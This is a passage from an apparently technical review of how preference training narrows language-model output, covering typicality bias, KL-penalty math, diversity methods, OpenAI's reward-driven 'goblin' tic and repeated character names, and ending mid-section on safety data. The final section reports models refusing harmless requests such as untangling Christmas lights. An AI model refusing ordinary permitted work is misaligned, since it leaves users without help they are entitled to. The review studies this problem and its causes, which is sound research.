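Zhang and colleagues used base models to measure typicality, since text that is probable under a base model resembles much of its training data. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair were to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They then checked whether the more probable answer in each pair tended to have the higher helpfulness rating.

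The test used a Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), A wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The score here included a weight α on typicality, with α = 0 meaning no bias. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Each standard deviation of extra typicality raised an answer's odds of winning by 42% to 47%. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

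They also tested five smaller base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four more preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets don't rate correctness separately, so the preferred answers may simply have been better. The ratings in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

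Even the HelpSteer test compared answers matched only on correctness. A clumsy or confusing answer is less probable and less helpful, so part of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

### How a small bias becomes a repeated joke

The next step is to work out what preference optimization does with such a bias. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and let q(y) be the answer's true quality. The reward is then

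r(y) = q(y) + α log π₀(y)

Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximize the average reward minus β times a KL penalty:

average of r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The best solution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, note that the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise.

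Now insert the biased reward. The factor exp(α log π₀(y) / β) is the same as π₀(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, so it cancels, leaving the starting model's distribution raised to a power greater than 1. Suppose the model can produce three equally good jokes about coffee and α/β = 2, so the power is 3.

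| Joke | Before | Before, cubed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

The effect is the same as sampling whole jokes at a temperature of one third. Variety falls from the equivalent of 2.8 equally likely jokes to 1.9. With α/β = 9, joke A would have a probability of 99.4%.

The result depends on the jokes being about equally good. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, joke C would catch up with joke A if it won 57% of comparisons on quality alone. The derivation also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the same model is used to measure typicality and to anchor the KL penalty. In practice the anchor is often the SFT checkpoint, while the HelpSteer test used base models to measure typicality.

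The measured α can't be used directly in the formula either, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of equal length, the right weight is the estimate divided by the number of tokens. For a joke of 20 tokens, 0.57 becomes about 0.03, and a power of 3 would require a β of about 0.014, which is low but realistic. For a story of 500 tokens, the same β gives a power of only 1.08, although long answers also differ more in total log-probability, which partly offsets this.

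A larger problem is that biased preference data can't explain variety lost before preference training starts. Zhang and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 on poems. With ordinary prompts, the diversity score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came at SFT, much as in Olmo 3's Think version. The bias may well matter, but these figures don't support calling it the fundamental cause of mode collapse.

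### Collapse without biased raters

Fair raters would not prevent collapse. Plain reward maximization leads to it anyway, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* pointed out, and the KL penalty is supposed to help. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that at common settings the optimum itself has little variety, so better training would not fix the problem. For any two answers, it satisfies

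log(π*(A) / π*(B)) = log(π₀(A) / π₀(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

Dividing by a small β greatly enlarges the difference in reward. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward one e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other.

In effect, β sets how much more reward a rare answer needs to become more likely than a common one. In one of the paper's examples, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and an answer about seven times rarer has a reward of 1. The two are equally likely only when β is 0.13; the common answer is more likely above that value and the rare one below it.

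Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the same reasoning to disagreement among raters. If a share s of raters prefers A to B, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a gap of log(s / (1 − s)). When the starting model gives both answers the same probability, the final odds are

(s / (1 − s))^(1/β)

They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the trained model would give the majority's answer.

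| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

At β = 0.1, a 70/30 split becomes nearly unanimous. Even if the starting model had given the minority's answer 99 times as often as the majority's, the trained model would give the majority's answer 48 times as often as the minority's. The 52% row could describe two synonyms that raters prefer almost equally often. At the smallest β, the trained model would nearly always use the same one.

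These figures apply when the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly and training reaches the optimum. Real training often stops earlier, so actual models may be less extreme. Amplifying the majority can be useful when the minority votes are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise.

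Typicality bias gives the familiar joke a small advantage in reward, and a small β amplifies that advantage until the model tells the joke almost every time. A more accurate reward model doesn't remove the bias, because a model that predicts raters' preferences perfectly also reproduces their bias, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. This is more accurate than the account of Slocum and colleagues, who attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that as long as the penalty's weight, β, is above zero, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. In practice, that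 probability can be far too small to matter. Raising β also has a drawback, since it holds the model closer to a less helpful starting point.

### Equal rewards

With checkable rewards, every correct answer usually scores the same. The reward term in GX-Chen and colleagues' equation is then zero, so the correct answers keep the proportions they had relative to each other in the starting model, whatever the value of β.

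In practice, the model can lose more variety than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They repeated the runs with several values of β, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model was already more likely to output. According to the formula, it should have kept giving both numbers in their original proportions. One possible reason, from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. If β is small, a slight increase in the share of valid answers can then outweigh a large loss of variety.

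GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a quality threshold and picks the most common answer above it, z, as an anchor. Every answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β(log π₀(z) − log π₀(y))

The bonus for rarity exactly cancels the starting model's preference, so the three coffee jokes would each have a probability of one third. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs kept a nearly even split. Results were more mixed when the researchers trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on creative requests. The better of two MARA versions gave 4.6 functionally distinct answers on average, compared with 4.0 for both the original model and one trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. But its embedding-based diversity was 0.193, the same as with GRPO and lower than the original model's 0.220.

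### Verbalized sampling: asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of a single joke. The recommended prompt uses a system message to instruct the model to sample at random from the full distribution, or only from answers with a probability below 0.10. Lowering that limit produces more unusual answers.

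The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a particular joke when asked for one joke but a list of different jokes when asked for five. Also asking for each answer's probability should bring the answers closer to the base model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is possible if the model can state the probabilities accurately, which is a strong assumption. In a favorable example, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining dataset.

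The main experiments covered models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. For poems, stories and jokes, the researchers used 100 prompts each and collected 30 answers per prompt, five at a time. Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests, measured by the average distance between embeddings. On Tülu 3 after DPO, it raised the diversity score for poems from 10.8% to about 30%, still well below the base model's 45.4%.

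People noticed the difference as well. Raters compared pairs of answers on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more of a difference for poems and stories.

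An independent comparison in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on how much the probabilities contribute. It measured how many of the valid answers a model found on simple questions that have many. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all answers covered 93%, and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 78%. Most of this gap seems to come from the prompt format, because a plain request in the original prompt's format covered only 76%. With Llama 8B, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly in one format and by six points in the other. Someone who only needs a wide range of short answers can therefore start by asking for a list.

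The extra variety can be useful in training data, where it affects the weights of the next model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 math questions with each prompting method, then finetuned three small models on the questions and worked solutions. Without this finetuning, the models averaged 32.8% accuracy on three math tests. The average fell to 30.6% with questions from direct requests, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also lists verbalized sampling as a way to produce more varied candidates for preference data.

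The main drawback is the extra time and tokens the model uses to write five answers when the user needs only one. Asking for too many answers at once also lowers their quality. The basic version reduced writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and their quality improved with versions that ask the model to reason first or that spread the requests over several turns. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so a user who asks for one coffee joke will still get the usual one.

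### Soft Preference Learning: separating variety from the starting model

Slocum and colleagues change the training objective. The KL penalty combines an entropy term, which favors variety, with a reference term, which favors answers that the starting model finds likely. In ordinary preference optimization both have the weight β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives entropy its own weight, η. (The paper calls it α, but it has nothing to do with the typicality weight.) With H for entropy, the objective becomes

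average of r(y) + η H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

When a share s of raters prefers one of two answers, the optimum gives that answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y)^(β/η) · s^(1/η)

Setting η = β gives the usual result. At η = 1, the final split matches the raters' preferences, except for a small influence from the starting model. The ratio η/β acts as a temperature on complete answers instead of single tokens, so the most preferred answer stays the most likely.

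However, restoring a 70/30 split takes a ratio of 10 when β = 0.1 and both answers start out equally likely. A ratio of 2 still gives the majority's answer 98.6% of the time, and a ratio of 4 gives it 89%. Typicality bias may be easier to correct. With the biased reward from earlier, setting η = α + β in this objective cancels the sharpening, so a ratio of 3 would return the three coffee jokes to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

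To test the method, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and ratios from 1 to 11. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts and compared three measures of diversity with three measures of quality. In all nine combinations, SPL gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a higher sampling temperature. In six, it also beat every other sampling method they tried. One request was for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative. Both DPO stories shown in the paper are about a Dr. Amelia and her father, and at a temperature of 1.4 one story broke down into fragments of code. The SPL stories had different doctors and relatives.

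Variety also helped with hard math problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, SPL needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved in 128. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best.

SPL changes the weights, so each value of η requires another training run. Raising η eventually lowers quality, though even the highest settings did not produce the mostly nonsensical text that high sampling temperatures did. The best results came from moderate values, well short of matching the raters' split.

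### DivPO: preferring rare good answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change the examples. DPO often trains on pairs made up of the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring answer to a prompt. Their method, DivPO, pairs a rare good answer with a common poor one:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
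2. A threshold, ρ, selects the answers near the top and bottom of the range. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ = 30%, answers of at least 7 count as good and answers of at most 3 as poor.
3. The most unusual good answer becomes the preferred one, and the most common poor answer becomes the rejected one.

An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because it contains rare words, or because another language model labels it unusual. Preference pairs built on the first criterion directly oppose typicality bias, since the model gives the preferred answers a lower probability.

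In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 people with each version of the model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid outputs. When the model produced fresh answers throughout training, these ratios averaged 8.5% with DPO and 54.1% with the best version of DivPO, which is more than six times as high. The abstract's 45.6% improvement is the difference in percentage points. Quality scores were about the same, and 99.8% of DivPO's outputs were valid. This task didn't really test the contrast between good and poor answers, because all valid outputs received the same reward and DivPO mainly compared the rarest with the most common.

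The second test asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ = 30%, DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. Training also takes considerable computation, since the researchers generated and scored 100 answers for each of 5,000 titles. They measured diversity only in wording.

Lanchantin and colleagues then gave the five-word lists to the original Llama model and had it write a one-paragraph story from each. Stories from the DivPO lists with ρ = 30% had 15% more distinct words than stories from the DPO lists, and their quality score was about 2% lower. At ρ = 50%, they had 30% more distinct words and scored about 7% lower.

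## OpenAI's goblins: how a rewarded phrase spreads through reused model output

Typicality bias favors answers that are already common, but a badly aimed reward can also make a rare word common. The best-documented case is in OpenAI's report *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026), which explains why the company's models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

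OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures increased again, and this time the company looked for the cause.

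### Tracing the habit to a reward

The researchers began with where the words clustered. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that described the model as a playful, nerdy mentor and told it to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the relative rates:

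Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality. OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet trend as the cause, since that should have affected all responses more evenly. But a prompt for playful language will produce some mentions of goblins by itself, so their concentration in Nerdy responses didn't explain why they became more common with each release.

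OpenAI suspected that the goblins came from the reinforcement learning that taught its models to follow personality instructions. In this training, a model writes many answers to the same task, called rollouts, and reward signals score them. With help from Codex, the company's coding agent, the researchers compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the rollouts with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

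Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks simply invite both monsters and high scores. It doesn't isolate the word itself, however. An answer with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout, and playfulness is what the reward was for. A cleaner test would swap the goblin for a neutral image, leave the rest of the answer alone and score it again, but OpenAI doesn't report one. The 76.2% also describes how often creature answers had the advantage, not how large it was. (It need not have been large, since a weak KL penalty lets training amplify small differences in reward.)

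Goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only when that prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 2% to 6%, a rate of 0.02% without it would have risen to about 0.06%. The same weights produce the answers in both cases, and nothing in reinforcement learning confines a habit to the prompt under which it was rewarded. OpenAI concluded that the wider habit probably came from Nerdy training.

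### From rewarded answers to the next training set

The report also describes a second way for a tic to spread, through the reuse of a model's own answers:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more frequent in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of these rollouts as example answers in SFT.
5. The model trained on them produces the word even more readily.

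A calculation with made-up numbers shows how quickly this can work. Suppose 0.1% of a model's ordinary answers mention a goblin, and the reward has pushed the share to 10% under the Nerdy prompt. Developers then build a new SFT set in which 5% of the examples are Nerdy answers stored without their prompt. The share of examples with a goblin is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%

A model that fits this data mentions goblins six times as often as before in ordinary conversation. The data no longer contains the personality prompt, so retiring the personality would no longer help. If the new model then goes through the same reinforcement learning, it starts with a higher rate of goblin mentions.

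OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Fixes that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

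OpenAI's employees noticed the creature habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction and still saw the habit in its own traffic, according to the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. The blogger spent about an hour trying to get a goblin out of GPT models in simple one-question chats and failed, which suggests that a tic can be obvious across many conversations but hard to reproduce by hand.

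### What OpenAI's evidence leaves open

The report doesn't explain where the goblins came from. OpenAI concedes that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1, and the blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found goblins and gremlins appearing regularly in personal chats from late March 2025, more than half a year earlier. People on Tumblr and Reddit have long called themselves goblins, so the pretraining data is a plausible source of the habit, which the Nerdy reward would then have amplified.

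OpenAI also didn't measure how much each route contributed. Goblin mentions rose in parallel with and without the prompt, which suggests transfer within a training run. Goblins also appeared in GPT-5.5's SFT data, which suggests reuse but doesn't prove that they came from Nerdy rollouts. Separating the two routes would require retraining a model without the reward or without the reused answers, and the report describes no such run. It also gives no figures for a model trained after the cleanup.

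Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the transfer in a controlled experiment on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated goblin-filled answers to ordinary requests and used them for supervised finetuning under different system prompts. They then counted goblins in new answers under the training prompt and under others. The table shows averages over three persona prompts.

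| Goblin training | Answers with goblins, same persona prompt | Answers with goblins, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

With persona training alone, the goblins stayed almost entirely within the persona, including when the prompt copied the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When the model had earlier been trained without a system prompt, persona training spread the habit outside the persona too, where the rate reached 68.0%. Most of that came from the earlier training, but persona training still added about 22 points, compared with almost nothing in a fresh model.

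So transfer isn't automatic, and it seems to depend on whether the model already has the habit by default. The early goblins in Ace Linguist's chats suggest that OpenAI's models already had it, and reusing Nerdy answers would have strengthened it. The comparison is limited because Zhao and colleagues put a goblin in every training answer and used SFT, whereas OpenAI's models learned from rewards.

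The same study tested two ways to keep a habit from spreading to other prompts. The standard prompt "You are a helpful assistant" produces behavior close to a model's default, and goblins learned under it spread widely. In Qwen3-4B, they appeared in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty on changes to the answers the model gives without a system prompt, that rate fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Adding the original model's answers to prompts without a system message to the training data worked about as well (4.0%), so reused output can also limit the spread of a tic.

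### Finding stock phrases by comparison with human text

OpenAI checked for goblins because one employee happened to have noticed them. A systematic search compares a model's writing with people's. In Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, the measure is a simple ratio of frequencies for each word or phrase p:

ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

They had each model write 2,000 pieces in response to creative writing prompts from Reddit. They took human word frequencies from the wordfreq database, and human phrase frequencies from Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg. They removed common function words before counting phrases. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as it appears in the human data, and the phrase "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often. Some models used the pattern "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people do. The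 lists of overused phrases were similar within a model family but differed between families, so a list made for one model may miss phrases that another overuses.

Very high ratios can be misleading. If people use a name once in a hundred million words and a model uses it a hundred times per million, the ratio is 10,000, mostly because the name is so rare in human writing. A common sentence pattern can have a much lower ratio and still appear far more often in the model's output, so it helps to look at the model's absolute rate as well.

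The human text also has to serve the same purpose as the model's. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation calls for. Technical terms often need repeating, and reassurance may suit a personal conversation, so counting alone can't identify a tic. Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of responses that contain the expression and the share in which a human judge finds at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. OpenAI's frogs could score high on the first measure and low on the second. Wu and colleagues also recommend finding candidate phrases in one sample and testing them in another, and adjusting for length, because longer answers give any phrase more chances to appear.

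OpenAI calculated its 175% figure against a different baseline, ChatGPT's own earlier output. This works well for catching a sudden change, but it misses habits the earlier model already had.

### Elias, Elara and the lighthouse

Fiction is a second example. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models using prompts as simple as "Write a story." More than half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character named Elias. At least one of just eleven words, all names, occupations or places, appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

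"Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in these stories and 2.7 times per million in contemporary novels. The training data of Olmo 3, one of the four models, partly explains this. The name appeared 52.7 times per million words in the stories used after pretraining. Only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of the eleven words, but the share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the preferred DPO answers and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

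A model that simply copied the frequencies in its training data would thus mention lighthouses far less often. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and toward the safe remainder. The large amount of fan fiction in the training data may also matter. Lighthouses could also be much more common in stories that follow a bare request for "a story" than in the training stories overall. Either way, reused model output probably played a part. "Elara" appears 108 times per million words in Olmo 3's post-training stories but only 1.2 times in fiction from the web, and other models wrote much of the post-training data.

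### What replaces a banned name

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, examined what happens when someone tries to suppress such names. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. Their measure, the Slop Ratio, is the probability that two characters picked at random have the same name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N named characters, then

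SR = Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 80 all have different names. The ratio is (20 × 19) / (100 × 99), or 0.038. If the model is banned from using Elara and calls all 20 Hemlock instead, the ratio stays at 0.038, although counting Elaras would suggest that the ban had worked completely. To expose such substitutions, the study splits the sum into one part for known names, which make up at least 2% of the characters in a model's normal stories, and another for all other names.

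The table compares normal stories with stories written under two interventions. In the first, the prompt listed the model's 20 most frequent names and forbade them. The second is speculative naming, the study's own method.

| Method | Slop Ratio, known names | Slop Ratio, other names | Real first names in English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.0703 | 0.002 | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.0021 | 0.0142 | 20% |
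| Speculative naming | 0.0000 | 0.0036 | 44% |

The ban nearly eliminated repetition of the known names, but repetition of other names rose about sevenfold. Gemma 3 27B replaced Tiber with Hemlock, Qwen 3.6 replaced Elara with Zog, and Ministral 3 replaced Elias with Veyra. The new names were also less natural. In German, the share of characters with a name from the civil register fell from 43% to 9%. Llama 3.3 70B rarely named its characters without the list of banned names, but with it produced 78 Zorvaths and 73 Zephyrines in about 200 stories.

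Such bans reduced repetition overall in tests by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, cutting the total ratio by more than three quarters, from about 0.072 to 0.016, although the researchers conclude that bans merely displace repetition. The vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names failed. It made repetition slightly worse in 13 of the 20 models, and the average change was not statistically significant.

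Some bans work during generation instead of through the prompt. The simplest kind blocks individual tokens, but if "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", blocking that token also blocks other words that start with it. Paech and colleagues' sampler waits until a whole forbidden phrase has appeared, returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. It suppressed every listed phrase without reducing writing quality, but it cut generation speed by 69% to 96%.

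They also trained the ban into the model's weights with Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). FTPO trains only on the token where a banned phrase would begin. It raises the scores of several alternatives above that token's score and keeps the scores of other tokens close to their original values. On Gemma 3 12B, it removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases while quality stayed within 1% of the original. Ordinary DPO removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. These removal rates count only listed phrases, so they don't show whether the model began overusing others instead. In the name study, an FTPO version of Gemma 3 27B had about half the original's Slop Ratio (0.044 compared with 0.091), but Tiber remained its most common name. When the prompt also banned its most common names, the model named 51 characters Fitzwilliam.

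Speculative naming doesn't rely on a fixed list. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. A program picks the most probable set in which each name belongs to fewer than 2% of characters, both in the model's normal stories and in the current run. If no set qualifies, it picks the one with the least-used names. The program updates its count throughout the run, so a name that the model starts to overuse is soon excluded too. The method lowered the Slop Ratio by 95%, and the placeholders and multiple proposals lowered it by 89% without the count. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. In a small blind test, three readers found its names more natural than the usual ones in 6 of 8 decided comparisons, too few to establish a preference.

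After a ban like the one on goblins, a check should cover related words and overall repetition as well as the banned word, because the model may switch to a similar word. OpenAI's instruction reduced this risk by ruling out other creatures too. Removing the reward is still the better fix, because a reward for playful creatures could lead the model to overuse another one.

Stories can be alike even when their characters' names vary. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, every story had to include five given images or words. Without this requirement, the stories became more alike, whatever the characters were called. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) asked annotators which of two stories was closer in plot to a third. Stories by models resembled one another far more than human stories written for the same prompts did. Telling the models what to avoid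 or changing the temperature didn't help much.

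## Refusing harmless requests: safety examples, their wording and their share of the data

Developers teach models to refuse by finetuning them on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the models often then refuse harmless requests that contain similar words. A stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a more serious flaw than an overused name in a story, because it replaces the answer.

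Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, gave four models 340 harmless prompts of twelve types and judged the answers by hand. Two of the prompts were "How do I destroy my inbox before Monday morning?" and "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" Averaged over the types, the rate of full and partial refusals was 3.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 5.4% for Llama-3.3, 21.1% for DeepSeek-Coder and 27.4% for Qwen2-VL. (The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, which disagrees with its table.) Qwen2-VL refused 40% of the requests about harmless targets, such as the Christmas lights, and 48% of the questions about historical events, but none of the requests for definitions.

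Some of the partial refusals were reasonable, for example when a model replied that it didn't know a fictional character's passport number. The two models with the fewest false refusals also declined fewer of the benchmark's harmful prompts, 81% and 84% compared with 91% for Qwen2-VL. A low false refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of harmful compliance.

### The share of refusals in the data

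*Fine-tuning best practices*, OpenAI's guide for customers of a finetuning service it is now winding down, warns that a tuned model will probably refuse too often if 60% of the responses in its training set decline to answer but only 5% should do so in use. The figures are illustrative and the guide reports no experiment, but the warning follows from the SFT loss, which rewards a model for reproducing the frequencies in its data.

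Suppose the model has only one cue to go on, such as the word "kill", and the cue is r times as common among the refused prompts in the training set as among the answered ones. If a fraction q of the training answers are refusals, a model that fits the data refuses with odds of

r × q / (1 − q)

When the cue is equally common in both groups (r = 1), the model refuses 5% of the time if q is 5%, and 60% of the time if q is 60%. With r = 3, the rates are 14% and 82%. A model that could tell exactly which requests were harmful would not depend on q at all, so the share of refusals matters most for requests that are hard to classify. (A set full of one-line answers can make short answers too common in a similar way.)

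In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the classic experiment on the amount of safety data. They finetuned LLaMA 7B and two other models on 20,000 general examples from Alpaca plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, each of which paired a harmful request with a safe reply from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the models much less harmful. The researchers checked for false refusals with 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, which consists largely of requests that only sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds in a garden. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA gave overcautious replies to more than half of these prompts.

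Those 2,000 examples were only 9% of the training set. The model still answered ordinary requests, so it had not simply become more likely to refuse everything. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test in which a language model compares answers, was 33%, compared with 30% without any safety examples. The formula shows how a small share can have such a local effect. With 2,000 refusals and 20,000 answers, a cue ten times as common among the harmful requests as among the others makes a refusal as likely as an answer. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training set had too few harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words. More of these requests would have made such cues less reliable.

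No single ratio suits every model. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, varied the share of general data from 10% to 60% during the safety finetuning of a small Portuguese model. False refusals did not fall steadily as that share rose, and the curve bent at 40–50%. LLaMA's share of general data was much higher, at 91%, yet it mishandled half of the XSTest prompts. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since the Portuguese model had already had general finetuning on 291,223 examples.

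Developers can also use fewer safety examples if they choose them well. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) favors harmful requests for which the model's own reply is furthest from a refusal. The researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B on seven ordinary tasks and added 1% safety examples. The model afterwards complied with an average of 59% of harmful requests when those examples were chosen at random, and 14% when they were chosen with this method.

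### Refusal triggers and matched harmless examples

Safety finetuning usually combines two goals in one loss, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write as

L = α Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)

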